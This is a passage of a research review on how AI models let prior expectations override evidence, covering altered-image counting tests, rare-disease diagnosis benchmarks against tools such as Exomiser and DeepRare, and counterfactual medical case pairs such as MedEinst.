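A prior against four-eared rabbits is reasonable, and by Bayes' rule it should prevail when a picture is unclear. But these pictures were clear to people, and the warning gave the models a good reason to drop the prior. Other work suggests that such models do weigh evidence, but give it the wrong weights. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models a picture and a written passage that disagreed. The more the researchers blurred the picture, the more the models favoured the passage. A formula that adds the model's prior to weighted evidence from the picture and the passage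 explained 69% to 86% of the variation in these preferences.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), showing models the original picture beside the altered one often helped with changes such as counts, but made them worse at judging whether an object was present. This is possibly because the original prompted them to answer based on what normally belongs there.

### Visual evidence that goes unused

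The last row of the table tests whether the models already had the information they needed. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes at each step of a model's computation. The model divides a picture into patches, gives each patch a score z, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of patch j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

Alzahrani and colleagues had marked the counted parts by hand, so they could measure how much attention those patches received. They examined two models, and when the answer was right, the patches received 35% more attention in one and 20% more in the other than when it was wrong.

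This could be only a correlation, since an easy picture might produce both more attention and a right answer. To test this, the researchers changed the attention directly by adding log α to the scores of the marked patches, which multiplies exp(z) by α. Suppose the ears receive 4% of the attention and α is 3. Their weight rises from 4 to 12 and the total from 100 to 108, so their share becomes about 11%. In some versions the researchers also cut off attention to the rest of the picture. They applied the change only to the 5% to 10% of the model's attention units that already focused most on the marked region.

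All 14 open-weight models improved, by between 0.9 and 5.8 points. The intervention added no information to the pictures, so where answers improved, the model already had usable evidence and was underusing it. The average gain of 3.3 points is small, and even that is on the high side because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best.

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, provides stronger evidence. It trained linear probes on the models' vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information. The probes were 95% accurate at counting legs, although the leading commercial models in the study almost never counted an altered animal's legs correctly. Because the probes were trained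 for exactly this task, their score doesn't prove that the rest of the model could have read the answer as easily. But it does suggest that much of the failure comes after the picture has been encoded. This is a kind of recognition-action gap, and a similar pattern appears in diagnosis when a single finding should overturn the common answer.

### The 2025 results and the effect of size

Vo and colleagues' study, the forerunner of *CounterCount*, found a much larger effect. They altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions, and grids of dots or tally marks, then tested five leading models of early 2025. The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers fit the unaltered version instead. When an animal had been given an extra leg, they were right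 2% of the time. Three of the five were reasoning models, and the best of these scored 20% overall.

Removing or replacing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut wrong answers that matched common knowledge from 76% to 35%. Other wrong answers must therefore have grown from about 7% to 27%. About half of the answers that no longer followed common knowledge were still wrong, so weakening a model's expectations isn't enough to make it count correctly.

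Some of those pictures were also difficult for people, who scored from about 45% to 96% under time limits. The failures in *CounterCount* are less extreme but easier to interpret, because its numbers are smaller and people scored almost perfectly.

The two studies also differ on whether larger models do better. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than smaller ones and gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally did better and gave the usual number less often. The exception was Gemma-3, which became less accurate and gave the usual number more often as its size increased.

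The families that got worse with size date from 2024 and early 2025, while the others in *CounterCount* are newer. Developers may have learned to avoid this problem in larger models, but this is a guess from a handful of families on two different tests. Even the best model in *CounterCount* scored far lower on pictures that contradict common knowledge than on normal ones.

### Whether broad pretraining is the cause

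These studies show that common knowledge can override what is in a picture. Neither study includes a model without broad pretraining, so they don't show that it made the models worse at counting. Such a model would be hard to build, because it would need enough training to understand a question about ears, and any large collection of rabbit photographs would teach it that rabbits have two ears.

The usual number also resembles the misleading clues that Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied, which image classifiers learned with or without pretraining. So a counting network trained only on ordinary animals might well make the same mistake.

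Two of Vo and colleagues' results also suggest that the breadth of pretraining isn't the whole explanation. One comes from the grids, where every cell but one followed a pattern and the models had to count the shapes in the odd cell. The models couldn't have learned from the web what that cell should contain, yet they were right only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. So models can also form a misleading expectation from the picture itself.

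Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which had specific training in counting, averaged 36% on the altered pictures, against 17% for the five leading models, and gave the expected wrong answer less than half as often. Broad pretraining evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning to count more carefully, though these two models differ from the other five in too many ways to isolate the effect of the counting training.

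### How far the newest models have closed the gap

*CounterCount* probably understates what the best current systems can do. Its main results come from models with reasoning switched off, and the two commercial models it includes, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were not their makers' strongest. Three other tests from 2026 cover stronger models, but none uses matched normal and altered pictures, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of common knowledge.

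The most encouraging result is from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

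Some of that drop occurs because all four answers must be right. A model with an independent 97% chance on each question would get all four right about 89% of the time. The types of error are more informative. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual perception than with text, consistent with the small gain in *CounterCount*.

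*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results, again on questions that people can answer easily. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the 2,876 questions in at least one of three tries. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better on those.

How the researchers chose their questions probably explains much of the difference from Google's results. Kelly and colleagues kept a question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so many of their questions were easy for most models. Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had mastered. Their scores show that hard cases remain, but give little indication of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

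The lowest scores come from ActiveVision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces this test, which is designed so that a single description of the picture isn't enough to answer the question. The tasks include following a tangled rope from one end to the other and finding small differences between two panels. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5 did best among the models with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum improved its score by only eight points, while its cost per question rose almost a hundredfold.

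Common knowledge helps little in ActiveVision because a program generated the shapes and paths at random. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the picture, GPT-5.5 got 2 of the 85 questions right, the same number as when it had the picture but did not use reasoning. The low scores therefore come mainly from a failure to extract information from the picture.

The models still fell back on a default answer. In two of the panel-comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 without reasoning missed 73% of the real differences. At its three highest reasoning settings, it missed all of them, answering "none" almost every time.

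Letting models write and run their own image-processing code helped far more than extra reasoning. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 50.6%, with the largest gains on tasks that a program could reduce to measuring and matching shapes. Many of the remaining errors came from code that misread shadows or textures, and the models often accepted the results even when a person could have seen the mistake at a glance.

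## Diagnosing rare diseases

The first question with rare diseases is whether a model has learned enough about them. A disease usually counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, and patients often wait around five years for a diagnosis. Most doctors will never see most of these diseases, but the web and the medical literature describe a great many of them, so broad pretraining should help with diagnosis.

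### Seven language models and a curated database

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven language models with Exomiser, a much narrower tool. Exomiser matches a patient's symptoms to an expert-built database of each disease's known features. It can also use genetic data, but in this test it had only the symptoms.

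The 5,213 patients came from published reports and had 378 genetic diseases between them. Curators had recorded their symptoms and test results in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard medical vocabulary, with an average of 16 terms per patient. Exomiser used these terms directly as input. For the language models, a program turned the terms into a short description that also gave the patient's age and sex. Each system returned a ranked list of possible diseases.

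Scoring such lists by hand is unreliable. In an earlier study, two scorers agreed on only 66% of their scores for 80 cases. Reese and colleagues instead used software to match each answer to Mondo, a catalogue that links the different names for a disease and groups related diseases. An answer was correct if it matched the confirmed diagnosis or named the slightly broader disease it belonged to, so "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as correct for "geleophysic dysplasia 2". This is fair, because no system had the genetic data needed to tell the subtypes apart, and the same rule applied to Exomiser. The software couldn't match 6% of the language models' answers, which is probably too few to explain the gaps below.

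| System | Right disease first | In top three | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best general model) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (best medical model) | 19% | 28% | 31% |

All four general models beat all three medical ones, and Exomiser beat all seven, whether patients had few recorded symptoms or many. The weakest medical model, Medfound-176B, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 0.1% of cases, but the version its developers had tuned for diagnosis wasn't available, so that score is poor evidence about the effect of medical training.

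Exomiser's strength is its curated database, and the medical models had broad pretraining too, since Meditron3-70B is a general Llama model with further medical training. The study therefore doesn't show that narrow training beats broad pretraining. It shows that what these models learned in pretraining was a poor substitute for a curated database, but it can't show how they would have done without pretraining.

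The test also suited Exomiser. Several of the researchers had helped develop Exomiser, and the cases were already described in the standard terms it uses, unlike real hospital notes. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how using only these terms affects RaDaR, their own 32-billion-parameter language model. With full records from one Beijing hospital, RaDaR had the right disease among its first five answers for 67% of patients. With only the standard terms, this fell to 35%, and results dropped similarly at two other hospitals. A language model can use details that the standard terms leave out, but Reese and colleagues' test didn't include them.

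### Describing a disease and thinking of it

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge rather than diagnosis. They gave six models the names of 10,892 rare diseases and asked for each disease's main features and the genes that cause it. They compared the answers with curated lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a model lists 10 features, the curated list has 20 and they share three, the index is 3/27, or about 0.11.

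The median index was below 0.10 for all six models. The models did better with genes, and the best, Claude 3.7, recalled a median of 64% of the genes on record. Some of the mismatch comes from gaps in the curated lists. The researchers checked 130 unexpected features, each affecting a part of the body for which one database listed nothing. About 42% had support in published reports, another 27% were in a second database, and 31% were wrong.

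Groza and colleagues then tested the models' lists in LIRICAL, a diagnostic program that uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each disease from a patient's symptoms. They replaced its database with each model's lists and ran it on about 8,000 patients. LIRICAL did as well with Claude's lists as with the curated lists from Orphanet, a rare-disease catalogue, but it did better with its usual database. When the models had to diagnose the same patients directly, they seldom included the right disease in their first ten answers for more than 10% of patients.

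So the models had learned a good deal that they didn't use when diagnosing from symptoms. A likely reason is that a language model has to come up with the name of the disease itself, whereas LIRICAL checks the patient against every disease in its database.

Groza and colleagues found no meaningful link between how common a disease is and how well the models described it, yet diagnostic accuracy falls steeply as diseases get rarer. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open-weight models of the kind a hospital could run itself. For diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 people, the models ranked the right one first about 40% of the time. For rarer diseases, no model did so more than 4.6% of the time. These findings may be consistent, because a model may be able to describe a very rare disease when given its name but fail to suggest it when given the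 symptoms.

Some of that drop could come from a prior suited to an ordinary clinic, because patients with the rarer diseases outnumbered the others in the test collection by about four to one. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether accuracy is lower on the rarest diseases because less has been written about them, as happened with rare concepts in CLIP's training data. The gap remained when they compared diseases that appeared equally often in text, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out this explanation.

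Better confidence estimates can't make up for accuracy this low. If a model is right in a share p of all cases and answers only the share c in which it is most confident, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't exceed p/c. At 4.6% accuracy, a model that answers only one case in ten will be right at most 46% of the time, even if those cases include every one it would get right. In practice, the models were badly overconfident about the rarest diseases.

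*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 15 studies. In the 19 results it pooled, the right disease came first 43.3% of the time, but the results varied so widely that the average means little. The mix of diseases seems to matter a great deal. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up 53% of those in the Phenopacket Store, the collection that supplied Reese and colleagues' patients, and the best language models working alone scored 20% to 24% there. Such diseases make up 29% of those in RareBench, where the models scored 32% to 46%, and under 2% of those in a Chinese collection, where one model reached 64.5%. Rarity doesn't explain all of the variation, because scores were only 16% to 20% on another collection with about the same share of these diseases as RareBench.

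Broad pretraining does seem to help models diagnose rare diseases in less common languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the same 4,917 cases in ten languages. The model ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and between 16.9% and 20.6% in the other nine languages. It scored about 18% in Czech, even though Czech accounts for only about 1% of web pages and English for 43%. GPT-4o could therefore apply in other languages what it had probably learned mostly from English text. Experts had translated the symptoms and the model could answer in English, so the task was easier than a consultation held entirely in Czech.

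### Results for 2026 models

Most of the models that Reese and colleagues tested date from 2024, but newer ones have not clearly done better on similar cases. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the symptoms of 873 patients from the Phenopacket Store. Working alone, it ranked the right disease first in 22.9% of cases, about the same as o1-preview. The two studies used different patients and scoring, so GPT-5.4 could be modestly better, but it is unlikely to be much better. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

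Jiang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. For diseases affecting fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, the model ranked the correct disease first 18.6% of the time, or 22.4% with reasoning switched on. That is far better than the small models did, so size helps. A simple program that the researchers wrote to match symptoms to curated disease profiles scored 25.6%, but its lead over the 22.4% could be due to chance. Exomiser scored 13.3%, but it ranked genes rather than diseases, so its score isn't strictly comparable. For the rarest diseases, the best language models have roughly caught up with symptom matching, though both usually rank the wrong disease first.

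### When medical training helps

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a medical model doing worse than a general one. Among diseases with ten or fewer patients in the test data, the general model DeepSeek-V3 was more than 80% accurate on 23.5% of the diseases, compared with 2.5% for the medical model Baichuan-M1.

However, the general models in such comparisons are usually much larger than the medical ones. Jiang and colleagues included one fairer comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and a medical model built from it. On the rarest diseases, the medical model scored one percentage point lower. Medical training made almost no difference here, which suggests that size accounts for much of the gap in the other comparisons.

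Training on some diseases can also fail to carry over to others. In Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis, a fine-tuned model called MINT ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training and 7.0% when it hadn't. A model that could retrieve information scored 13.8% on the diseases missing from MINT's training. In *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found that models fine-tuned on simulated patients generalised poorly.

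RaDaR is the best counterexample. Chen and colleagues built it by training an existing general reasoning model on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones. RaDaR scored 67% on the Beijing hospital's records, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-R1, a general model about 20 times its size. In a randomised trial, physicians with access to RaDaR and the internet were 21 percentage points more accurate than those with the internet alone.

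Chen and colleagues also report that RaDaR beat Exomiser on Reese and colleagues' cases, listing the right disease among its first five answers 48.2% of the time. Reese and colleagues' figures imply that Exomiser's top-five score is between 46.3% and 58.5%, so the result may depend on the scoring. Some of the same patients may also appear in the published case reports used to train RaDaR. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that medical training can help, provided there is enough of it and it covers enough diseases.

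### Published cases in the training data

The same worry applies to general models. Every patient in Reese and colleagues' test came from a published report, and the medical literature used to train a model may include that report and the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis rated this kind of leakage a serious risk for 18 of its 19 results.

Leakage would raise the language models' scores, so it can't explain why they scored lower than Exomiser. A score of 23.6% also suggests that they hadn't memorised many of the cases, or couldn't recognise them once a program had reduced them to lists of symptoms. But leakage may have raised Exomiser's score too, because curators build disease profiles from the same literature. Jiang and colleagues controlled for this by leaving a patient's own source out of the profiles, and their symptom-matching program still did at least as well as the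 largest language model.

In *GraphRareBench*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built artificial cases from curated disease profiles instead of using case reports. They usually gave each case four symptoms, and replaced nearly all the symptoms with slightly more general ones. Each system then ranked a fixed set of candidates, typically 69 diseases. The score was the average of 1/rank, so ranking the correct disease first earned 1 and ranking it fourth earned 0.25. LIRICAL scored 0.50, Exomiser 0.32 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of V4-Pro, 0.25. Using artificial cases removes the language model's possible advantage, but it gives LIRICAL and Exomiser an advantage because they rely on the same kind of curated profile.

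### Letting the model look things up

If the main problem is missing or unused knowledge, access to a database should help, and it does. In DeepRare, a system Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, a language model uses more than 40 tools. The model first gathers papers, guidelines and records of similar patients. It then proposes diagnoses, searches for evidence for and against each one, and starts again if the evidence supports none of them.

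DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57% of cases on average across its main test collections, compared with 33% for the best language model working alone. Across five public collections, using GPT-4o within DeepRare instead of alone raised this rate from 26% to 55%, and using DeepSeek-V3 within it raised the rate from 27% to 57%. The models' pretraining was unchanged, so the gains came from the system's tools and the procedure for using them.

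Zhao and colleagues also gave DeepRare and Exomiser both symptoms and genetic data from patients at two Chinese hospitals. DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first for 69.1% of 168 patients at one hospital and 63.6% of 162 at the other, compared with 55.9% and 58.0% for Exomiser. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so the comparison measures what the rest of the system adds. With symptoms alone, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first for only 39.9% and 33.3% of the same patients.

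In another comparison, DeepRare and five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases diagnosed 163 cases. DeepRare ranked the right disease first 64.4% of the time, and the physicians did so 54.6% of the time. The physicians could use search engines but not AI tools. Like DeepRare, they worked only from a list of standard terms. Doctors don't normally diagnose patients this way, so the result doesn't show that DeepRare would beat them in a clinic.

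Tests of a later system, liteOdyssey, show in more detail where the gains come from. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues gave a language model access to public databases and a written diagnostic procedure. Clinicians had revised the procedure after reviewing its failures on 50 practice cases. On the 873 Phenopacket Store patients, GPT-5.4's score rose from 22.9% to 59.6%. The researchers then added the parts one at a time and scored the results under a stricter rule.

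| What GPT-5.4 had | 573 further cases | 150 cases of poorly indexed diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| A better prompt | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| The prompt and databases | 48.7% | 30.7% |
| The full procedure | 56.4% | 60.7% |

A better prompt didn't help, so the model wasn't failing just because it needed clearer instructions to use what it had already learned. Databases helped most on the 573 cases. For the poorly indexed diseases, many of which were probably described only recently, the procedure and its specialised tools added a further gain as large as the one from databases. Access to information also made the choice of model less important. With the same procedure, a Qwen model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time scored 57.2% on the Phenopacket Store.

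These gains may not carry over fully to new patients. The Phenopacket Store comes from published reports, and a system that searches the medical literature could in principle find the report on the very patient it is diagnosing. The researchers also tried liteOdyssey, with GPT-5.3, on 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people who remain undiagnosed after standard investigations. After some adaptation to these patients, the system ranked the right disease first in 20.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. Physicians reviewed a sample of the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and judged the diagnosis exact in 31.8% of cases for liteOdyssey and 26.6% for the model alone. These patients were much harder to diagnose, which could explain the smaller gain even if the system had not found patients' own reports in the earlier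 test.

Even with good information, a model has to decide which findings matter. Three specialists reviewed each of 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five answers did not include the right disease. Factual errors in reasoning accounted for only 2.5% of the failures. In 38.5%, DeepRare chose a disease with nearly the same symptoms, and in 41%, the largest group, it gave findings the wrong weight. In some of these cases, it gave too much weight to a positive antibody test that occurs in many conditions and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer conditions.

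## Common diseases with one decisive unusual finding

With common diseases, missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation for a wrong diagnosis. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 recent models on medical exam questions, and the best scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing exam. Multiple-choice scores overstate what the models can do, since their average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the answer choices. Still, these models know a lot of everyday medicine. It is less clear how they respond when most of a patient's story suggests one familiar disease and a single finding points to another.

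### The Einstellung effect

Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people who had solved several water-jar puzzles with the same method kept using it on later puzzles that had a simpler solution. Doctors can fixate on a first impression in a similar way. According to *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), medical training teaches them to ask how the diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent.

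*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions designed so that the habitual answer is wrong. In one, a patient who takes a blood thinner has become less alert. That combination usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more information rather than order a head scan. Other questions give a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and a reason the threshold doesn't apply.

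The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and at least two of three physicians had to agree that each was reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring again with a special forehead cuff that doesn't exist. The models were also overconfident, often repeating the same wrong answer across 15 runs.

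Newer models have closed this gap. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same research group, tested them on the same questions. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did about as well as the physicians. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, Claude reliably got 55% right and 25% wrong. The questions are public, so some of the newer models may have trained on them. Five physicians are also too few to establish that any model is better than doctors.

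This test has no ordinary version of each question, so it can't fully separate fixation from general difficulty. Counterfactual pairs are better suited to that.

### How MedEinst builds a pair

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the largest such test, *MedEinst*, with 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. Each pair has an ordinary case and a "trap" case, in which one different finding is supposed to change the diagnosis.

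The patients come from *DDXPlus* (2022), a synthetic dataset in which a commercial rule-based program listed each patient's possible diagnoses and their probabilities. Chen and colleagues kept only patients whose correct diagnosis and closest alternative differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model then turned each record into a story, found the phrase that best supported the correct diagnosis over the alternative, and replaced it with a finding typical of the alternative.

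In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. A relative of his has had a collapsed lung. In the ordinary case, he has had one too, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. The two cases are otherwise identical. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

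Chen and colleagues use three measures. Let N be the number of pairs, C the number in which the model gets the ordinary case right, B the number in which it gets both cases right, and T the number in which it gets the ordinary case right but repeats that diagnosis for the trap case. Then

baseline accuracy = C / N

robust accuracy = B / N

trap rate = T / C

Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 ordinary cases right (a baseline accuracy of 54.3%). In the trap versions of those 54, it gave the correct new diagnosis about 16 times (a robust accuracy of 15.8% of all pairs), repeated the old diagnosis about 28 times (a trap rate of 51.9% of the 54) and gave some other wrong diagnosis about 10 times.

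### Three ways to fail

Chen and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to find out what went wrong. They had GPT-5 sort the failures into three types, and human experts checked a subset.

In the first type, which the researchers call blindness, the reasoning never mentions the changed finding. In "underthinking", the model mentions the finding but doesn't work out what follows from it. In "overthinking", it explains the finding away, sometimes by inventing a medical mechanism that makes it fit the original diagnosis. For GPT-5, the shares were about 35%, 43% and 22%. (The paper describes the last two as shares of a smaller group, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the failures.)

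GPT-5 therefore mentioned the decisive finding in nearly two-thirds of its failures. Those cases look like a recognition-action gap, as with the altered photographs. The other 35% are harder to interpret, because a model may detect a finding without mentioning it.

### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

Chen and colleagues conclude that better models are more vulnerable, which they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that a model that has learned the usual patterns of disease more thoroughly will be more confident in its first impression, and so more likely to disregard a finding that contradicts it. If that were right, broad pretraining would make models worse in these cases.

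They compared their own system, ECR-Agent, with ten general models, five medical models and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. The table shows some of the results. The last column, B / C, is calculated from their figures. It is the share of trap cases a model got right among the pairs whose ordinary case it also got right.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trap rate | Trap case right, given ordinary case right |
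|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7% | 6.2% | 54.2% | 22% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |
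| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 6.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 18% |
| ECR-Agent (uses Qwen3-32B) | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

The claim rests mainly on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had high trap rates and the highest baseline accuracy of the models working alone. But Lingshu-32B had a higher trap rate than GPT-5 with about half its baseline accuracy, and Baichuan-M2-32B, a much smaller medical model, had the highest trap rate of all. Across the 15 models working alone, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is about 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation falls to about 0.26 without Lingshu-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B, which got very few ordinary cases right.

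Chen and colleagues point out that model size doesn't predict the trap rate either. In the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 54.2% at 14 billion parameters to 43.3% at 235 billion, but in the Lingshu family it rose with size.

The trap rate is also a misleading way to compare models, because a model can lower it by giving a different wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower trap rate than GPT-5, but after getting the ordinary case right, both got the trap case right 29% of the time. The difference in their trap rates came entirely from other wrong diagnoses, which Claude gave 28% of the time and GPT-5 gave 19% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did do worse than either, but the weakest models were no better than Gemini.

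Outside medicine, some evidence suggests that larger models revise their expectations less. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) measured how much retrieved documents changed the probability that models assigned to answering "yes" to a question. The average change was 0.0074 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.075 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The smaller change isn't necessarily a fault, because the larger model may have had better reasons for its first answer.

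### Problems with the pairs

The way Chen and colleagues selected patients makes the scores hard to interpret. They wanted cases where a model would have to weigh the evidence, so they chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. But if those probabilities are accurate, even a perfect diagnostician could get only about half of the ordinary cases right. GPT-5's 54.3% may therefore be close to the best a model can do without learning how diagnoses are assigned in this dataset.

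Near-ties also weaken the explanation based on priors. If a model keeps the original diagnosis because that disease is more common, it should fail more often when the edit changes the correct diagnosis from a common disease to a rarer one than when it does the reverse. Chen and colleagues report trap rates for individual diseases but don't make this comparison, so the failures could equally come from the model giving too little weight to one sentence in a long story.

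The intended answer to a trap case is also less certain than the scoring implies. Three of the models being tested (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged each rewritten story, and at least two had to agree that it made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely". A diagnosis can meet that standard without being the only reasonable one. The young smoker with chest pain could have either condition, and a doctor would order a scan before deciding.

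Four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid, which is good evidence that most of the stories make medical sense. But they didn't diagnose the patients themselves, so there is no human score for comparison. Physicians averaged only 66% on Kim and colleagues' questions, so physicians might also score well below 100% on these pairs.

The 49 diseases all belong to a group that *DDXPlus* links to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems, so the results may not apply to other complaints. The way a case is told may also affect the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in different voices. For one case, 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease from a clinician's account, but 8 of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia when the story reflected the patient's cultural background. Larger models were more accurate overall but no less influenced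 by how the patient told the story. This suggests that larger size doesn't solve the problem, though not that it makes the problem worse.

### Improving the result without changing the model

ECR-Agent raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 40.3% to 69.5% and lowered its trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8%. As with DeepRare, the underlying model stayed the same.

ECR-Agent first has the model propose five diagnoses and, separately, list the patient's findings without regard to any diagnosis. It then searches the medical literature for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and checks whether each candidate would normally produce something the patient doesn't have. Each diagnosis receives a score,

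score = w₁ · matches − w₂ · conflicts − w₃ · missing findings

where the weights set how much each kind of evidence counts. The model uses these scores, its first impression and similar past cases to make the final decision.

Those past cases give ECR-Agent an advantage over the other models. It had practised on 853 labelled cases from the same source as the test, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, and the others had not. Without this practice, its baseline accuracy was 55.5% and its trap rate 38.3%, so the practice accounts for nearly half of the gain in baseline accuracy. It made little difference to how often the system got the trap case right after getting the ordinary case right. That rate was 36% without practice and 35% with it, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone.

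ECR-Agent sometimes reaches the right answer with unsound reasoning. For the young man with chest pain, it correctly chose pulmonary embolism. But its record of the evidence still lists a personal history of collapsed lung, which the edit had removed, and wrongly treats the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung.

### Later models on other pairs

No MedEinst results have appeared for the newest models, but two later tests use similar pairs. For one of them, *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had a three-person medical team, rather than a language model, write 217 pairs about mothers and children. Their trap rate counts any wrong answer to the changed case. It was 25.6% for GPT-5.4, 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.4% for GLM-5. By the same count, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71%. The cases in the two tests differ too much to credit the whole improvement to newer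 models, but within *MamaBench*, the models that did best on the original cases also tended to have the lowest trap rates.

The detailed results for one model suggest that this trap rate mostly measures how hard the changed cases are. GPT-4o, with an improved method for looking up medical references, got 64% of the changed cases right whether or not it had got the original right. MedEinst's three measures leave out cases where the model got the original wrong, so the same check isn't possible there.

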